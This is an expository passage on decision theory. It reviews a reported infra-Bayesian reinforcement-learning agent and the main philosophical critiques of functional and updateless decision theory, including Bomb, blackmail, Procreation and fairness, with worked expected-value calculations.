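Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, starts from a different problem. A real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so the true world will not be among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, without assigning probabilities to the members of the set. It evaluates each policy by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

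Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. Each member of its set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at

λ × E(f under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out part of the agent's possible history, the value of that part moves into the offset instead of disappearing.

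One experiment has two slot-machine arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world, there is nothing else to know. In a risky world, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 on the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the ordinary Bayesian agents start with a specific probability. Regret is how far an agent falls short of one that knows which world it is in.

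| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well in dangerous conditions as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe conditions its caution makes its regret about a hundred times as large.

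Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

Always taking one box is then worth 10α and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. This is the same threshold rule as before, since the small sum is a tenth of the large one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

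This is less of an advance on logical counterfactuals than it may seem. The agent knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula connecting the forecast to its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The formula plays the same role as the arrow in an FDT agent's graph, and in both cases somebody other than the agent supplied it. Worst-case reasoning played no part, because there was only one possibility to consider. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, unlike an EDT agent, which misrepresents the causal structure. Newcomb's problem can't show this, since both agents take one box. The Smoking Lesion might have shown it, but they tested neither that problem nor Counterfactual Mugging.

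One can work out roughly what the design would do in these cases. If its model of the Smoking Lesion contains no link from policy to lesion, it smokes, because smoking is better by $1,000 even in the worst case, where the agent is as likely to have the lesion as the model allows.

The method's verdict on Counterfactual Mugging is less clear. After tails, the heads branch contributes an offset of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to a policy of paying and nothing to one of refusing. Paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950, so the agent pays, as an updateless agent would. But the method also rescales the agent's beliefs after each observation so that a payoff of zero has a value of zero. If the agent does this separately for each policy, the rescaling removes the $5,000 and the agent refuses.

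Its answer to Newcomb's problem is also fragile. Suppose the agent isn't sure that the forecast depends on its policy, and allows that box B may be empty whatever it does. At the usual stakes, the worst case is then $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both boxes.

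## Where do the new theories give answers that critics reject?

An agent who pays Omega after tails gives up $100 to follow a good policy. Critics of FDT have looked for cases in which following a good policy requires a greater sacrifice, and in some of them the agent loses her leg or her life.

Two philosophers wrote the fullest critiques. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) aims to explain why academic decision theorists reject FDT, which many people in the online rationality community take very seriously. The two groups still disagree. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks no academic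 decision theorist accepts FDT, and reports that even Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, does not.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

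CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that it will kill her.

The story leaves open what the simulated agent saw, and a reader of MacAskill's critique pointed out that this matters. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would take Left, so a bomb in Left must be one of the predictor's rare mistakes. The real agent can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, which costs her $100 once in 10²⁴ cases. The updateless theories then give the same answer as CDT and EDT, that she should take Right when she finds the bomb.

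MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb. The predictor is then forecasting what the agent does when she sees a bomb, so her policy for that case affects whether the bomb is there. Let D be the value of her life in dollars.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Expected loss before she looks | Loss once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
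| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

Before she looks, Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT debate 1*, a forum post, defends FDT's answer on this ground. But once she has seen the bomb, taking Left saves her $100 and kills her.

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the most utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this.

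Demski replied that Left is optimal given the probabilities stated in the problem. He thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a theory by how well its followers do across every situation that process might produce. By this standard, the agent who burns took an extremely good bet and lost. A critic can answer that she isn't being offered a bet, since she can already see how it turned out. The same disagreement arises over Counterfactual Mugging, though losses there are much smaller and far more common.

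*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, defends Left differently. It says the agent doesn't know she will burn, because she might be the simulation. If the simulation takes Left, the real agent finds the box empty and saves $100. The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. Omega offers this person a box containing $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if tails. It would be pointless to ask what she should do given tails, because she can't tell how the coin landed.

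This defence works on causal grounds only if the agent is almost certain that she is the simulation. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and cares about what happens to the real agent. Taking Left saves $100 if she is simulated and kills her if she is real, so it is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.999% sure that she is simulated.

If she expects to take Left, she can be that sure she is the simulation, because the simulation always sees a bomb, while a real agent who takes Left sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. But if she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, and she has no reason to think she is one rather than the other. The argument therefore supports whichever choice she already expected to make.

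The argument that the agent might be a simulation also depends on how the predictor works. A reader of the 2025 post suggested a predictor who analyses the agent's brain without simulating it. FDT still seems to recommend Left in this case, but the agent has no reason to think she might be a simulation. Bentham's Bulldog also repeats earlier objections to such arguments, that the simulation might be unconscious or selfish.

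Other readers thought the note changes the problem. An agent who always did the opposite of what a truthful note predicted would make the predictor wrong every time, so a predictor this accurate couldn't leave everyone a truthful note. One reader concluded that the answer depends on when notes appear, and that on most assumptions FDT recommends Right. MacAskill can avoid this difficulty by specifying that the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, because an agent who sees an empty box then can't prove the forecast wrong.

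Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which nearly everyone who follows the policy pays for it. A predictor puts everybody to sleep and simulates each person. It wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate. If waking is worth W to the agent and losing the leg costs her L, cutting is the better policy when

0.999 × (W − L) > 0.001 × W,

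so an FDT agent cuts off her leg unless losing it would cost her at least about 99.9% of what waking was worth.

This case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, but nobody receives anything when the agent cuts off her leg, so the moral reasons for paying the driver don't apply. A defender of FDT can still say that nearly everyone awake to consider the question is awake because she would cut off her leg.

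*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) treats such recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, which is meant to make them easier to accept. But MacAskill's agent may never have committed to taking Left.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist can lock a company's files and demand $100 to release them. The extortionist also loses something if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked, but it loses its files if he misjudges it. According to the post, critics judge the decision by its outcome in the case where the prediction was wrong, while defenders judge the policy across all cases.

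Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received the blackmail letter.

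CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing. Payers always receive the letter and lose $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, refusing costs an average of e × $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore better when e is below 0.001.

| Chance of mistaken blackmail | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | FDT |
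|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent pays if the chance of a mistake is 0.011%, but they must mean 0.11%.

Refusing helps only if it makes the agent less likely to be a target. If the blackmailer targets payers with probability b and refusers with probability e, an FDT agent refuses when e/b is less than the demand divided by the damage. Here, that means it refuses only if payers are more than a thousand times as likely as refusers to receive the letter. If the blackmailer sends the letter to everyone, refusing doesn't prevent it, so an FDT agent pays.

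In Schwarz's version, the blackmailer demands just $1, and the agent faces ruin if her secret comes out. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. Schwarz thinks the agent would be insane not to pay, because she has already received the threat and can't choose never to have been blackmailed. He concedes that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its answer from premises the other accepts.

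A reader of Schwarz's post objected that FDT pays a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that FDT's answer depends on the blackmailer's error rate, but pointed out that FDT still refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough. For example, if ruin would cost an FDT agent $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 when the chance of mistaken blackmail is below one in a million.

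Schwarz also thinks we can design agents to resist blackmail by changing what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin the blackmailer along with herself than submit. In mechanical blackmail, she refuses if revenge is worth more than $999,000 to her, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. Similarly, a CDT agent cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma if she cares about her twin's winnings as much as her own. The same reader complained that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. The approach also doesn't help an agent who cares only about money, as agents in the thought experiments usually do.

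Blackmail also raises a technical problem for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can use a theorem by Joyce that derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires that the agent performs whatever act we suppose. But FDT evaluates refusing by supposing that FDT recommends it, and in that case the agent probably never receives the letter and so never refuses.

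### Procreation

Schwarz next objects that FDT makes an agent consider how its recommendations affect other people's lives. In *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends that he have children.

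Suppose a happy life without children is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with them is worth 2, and never existing is worth 0. Let p be his probability that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommends children, he expects 2. If it recommends against them, he expects 10 × (1 − p), because he then exists only if his father didn't follow FDT. FDT therefore recommends children when p is above 0.8. He knows that he exists, but the possibility of never existing still counts in the calculation because an FDT agent doesn't condition on what he observes. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and gets 10.

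The forum post that defends Left in Bomb replies that Procreation is unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows. If each father followed the same theory as his son, FDT agents would lead miserable lives and CDT agents would never have been born. This is a reasonable way to compare whole families that follow one theory, but it doesn't help the man in Schwarz's story, who can't change what his father believed.

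Some of Schwarz's readers argued that the story is impossible. The father would choose misery only if his own birth had depended on the same reasoning, and the same is true of the grandfather. There must have been an ancestor whose birth hadn't depended on it, and he would have had no children. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

Another reader's example, which Schwarz helped to clarify, doesn't involve family history. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Fred is free to keep all $20. But if FDT recommended keeping all the money, he would probably have received only $10, so FDT recommends returning $9 and keeping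 $11. Alice didn't need to predict what Fred himself would do.

### Which function is a machine computing?

In all these cases, FDT assumes we can tell who else is computing the agent's decision function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the two machines compute different functions. If it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function and write the answers differently. Each machine is physically the same whichever meaning the sign has.

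If that is right, even whether a simulation computes the agent's function depends on how we interpret its output, so an FDT agent should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

More flexible definitions create the opposite problem, because they allow one physical process to compute many functions. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure. If it did, then to suppose that her procedure returned a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, which could change her expected utility for reasons unrelated to her choice.

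The author of *Pragmatic FDT* replies that the two calculators are equivalent for any practical purpose. Let f and g be their functions, i a rule for translating inputs and o a rule for translating outputs. The functions match if

g(i(x)) = o(f(x))

for every relevant input x. Here, i leaves the inputs alone and o reverses the sign. The match has to cover only the part of each function that matters for the decision.

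A pragmatic FDT agent starts with what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that probably match her own decision-making, using ordinary evidence such as shared code or tests designed to make the two behave differently. She acts on a match only if doing so has a higher expected utility than CDT's choice. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so she ignores that possibility.

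In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if she assigns a probability above 0.001 to the forecast matching her decision. The same threshold applies to a CDT agent who suspects that her choice affects the box's contents.

She can use this procedure, but it means there is no single right answer for everyone with the same evidence, since two agents may choose differently because one is better at finding matches. The procedure also doesn't entirely avoid the question of what depends on her decision. She still has to distinguish a process that would follow a change in her reasoning from one that has merely agreed with it so far.

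Schwarz wonders why FDT needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which could easily be true. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar repair, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her procedure returned a particular answer. But this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, under which the agent still abstains from smoking when her policy is evidence of the lesion.

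She might try to avoid this by counting only what she learns about other *algorithms*. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case where the lesion is harmless by itself, but an algorithm checks whether she has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision is then evidence about the algorithm's output, so under the repaired theory she again should not smoke.

### From a gene to a simulation

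Even if we could always identify the agent's function, MacAskill thinks FDT would draw an implausible line between predictors and mere statistical signs. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes box B to contain the million. If no predictor is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking in the Smoking Lesion.

Now suppose that someone examines S, works out that it will make the agent take one box, and therefore puts in the million. MacAskill presumes that a defender of FDT would want to one-box here, because someone is predicting the agent's choice. But he sees no reason why it should matter that S's influence passes through another person. That person might barely understand what they are doing, or S itself might gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would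 switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

FDT can recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion because it treats the two problems as different. If they lie at opposite ends of a continuous range, that difference is in doubt, and a defender of FDT has to say what changes between them and why it matters.

One reply is that dependence can come in degrees. Let d be the increase in the probability of a full box when the agent supposes that her function returns "one box" instead of "both". One-boxing is better when d is above 0.001. If d changes smoothly along the range, the recommendation still switches suddenly, but the two choices are worth almost the same near the switch. EDT also behaves this way when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. This reply removes the arbitrary jump in value, but it requires a definition of d, which Yudkowsky and Soares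 don't provide.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the recommendation switches, and says that it can do so more than once:

| How the predictor works | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Uses only the agent's nationality | Two boxes |
| Is a shrewd human judge of character | Usually two boxes |
| Simulates the agent | One box |
| Simulates an agent who can tell whether she is simulated | One box if simulated, two if real |

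The second row is hard to reconcile with the threshold of 0.001, because at the usual stakes even a 1% chance that the judge's forecast follows her decision should make her take one box.

The first row comes from MacAskill, who imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so a predictor can beat chance by knowing only where someone comes from. He thinks most realistic predictors would be more like this one than like a simulator, so FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because people who favour one box don't usually care how the predictor makes its forecast.

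Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with two predictors that always agree. One checks for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with taking both boxes, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong about exactly the same people. Either way, the opaque box contains $3,000 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box contains $1,000. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses the gene test, but only the opaque box if it uses the simulation. Yet if both predictors sent in their forecasts and the first to arrive determined what was in the opaque box, nobody's winnings would depend on which arrived first.

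A defender of FDT can answer that the simulation and the genetic method agree about the choices people actually make, but would disagree if the agent's procedure returned something else. The simulation's forecast would then change, while her genes would stay the same. If she doesn't know which forecast will arrive first, she should take one box when the simulation has more than about a one-third chance of arriving first. This answer is consistent, but it again relies on supposing that her procedure returned something it didn't.

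### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems, meaning problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They need a restriction of this kind because a mind reader could give a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor responds only to the predicted choice.

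Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they admit in a footnote that they can't make this definition precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes any player who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. The game seems rigged against Fiona, but the definition appears to count it as fair because the punishment depends only on what each player does.

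Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead compare Fiona's result with a CDT agent's result against a copy of himself. But they have no general method for converting a problem unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another. Changing the father's theory in Procreation is the same kind of conversion, and people disagree about that one too.

Critics also ask what it means for an outcome to "depend only on" behaviour. Schwarz says a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. He sees no neutral definition on which FDT always does best.

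*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (July 2026) tries to defend the restriction. It requires that everyone, including a simulated agent, know which situations she might be in, and that predictors respond only to choices. This rules out the usual version of Schwarz's *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon gives the million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knew she might be in the demon's game, FDT would tell her to take both boxes, and the real agent would collect $1,001,000.

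Suppose she knows only that there is a probability r that the demon's game is the real one, and that both predictors are perfect. When she seems to be facing Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the better policy if

(1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000,

that is, if r is below about 49.97%. FDT thus adapts to how common such demons are, but it doesn't guarantee that she will do well in both games.

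The post also argues from symmetry that for every demon whose trick favours CDT, we can invent another whose trick favours FDT. If we give both the same weight, they cancel out, and FDT wins on the problems that remain. But this depends on the weights, which brings back the question of which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

Demski prefers to defend UDT because it has a clearer measure of success. A UDT agent's policy has the highest expected value according to her own prior, at least in problems with a single player and no uncertainty about mathematics. MacAskill objects that UDT would require someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches to keep choosing them after discovering that she likes hummus more. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich case, but someone who thinks she should take Right in Bomb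 won't accept the prior as the measure of success.

*Pragmatic FDT* points out that CDT has trouble with utility too, citing a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor voluntarily accepts a bet that loses money on average. The agent treats the prediction as independent of her choice, as in Ahmed's random coin case.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted from life, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill replies that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. In practice, he would want her to use simple rules of thumb, since nobody has time to calculate expected utilities for every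 decision.

He proposes that we use CDT to judge characters and rules as well as individual acts. Being a cooperative person may then be best because other people notice and respond, even though defecting is the right act in a particular prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation between judging characters and judging acts. They call a way of deciding "rational" only if we should keep it according to our best theory, and according to CDT, people who follow CDT should abandon it before they meet a predictor.
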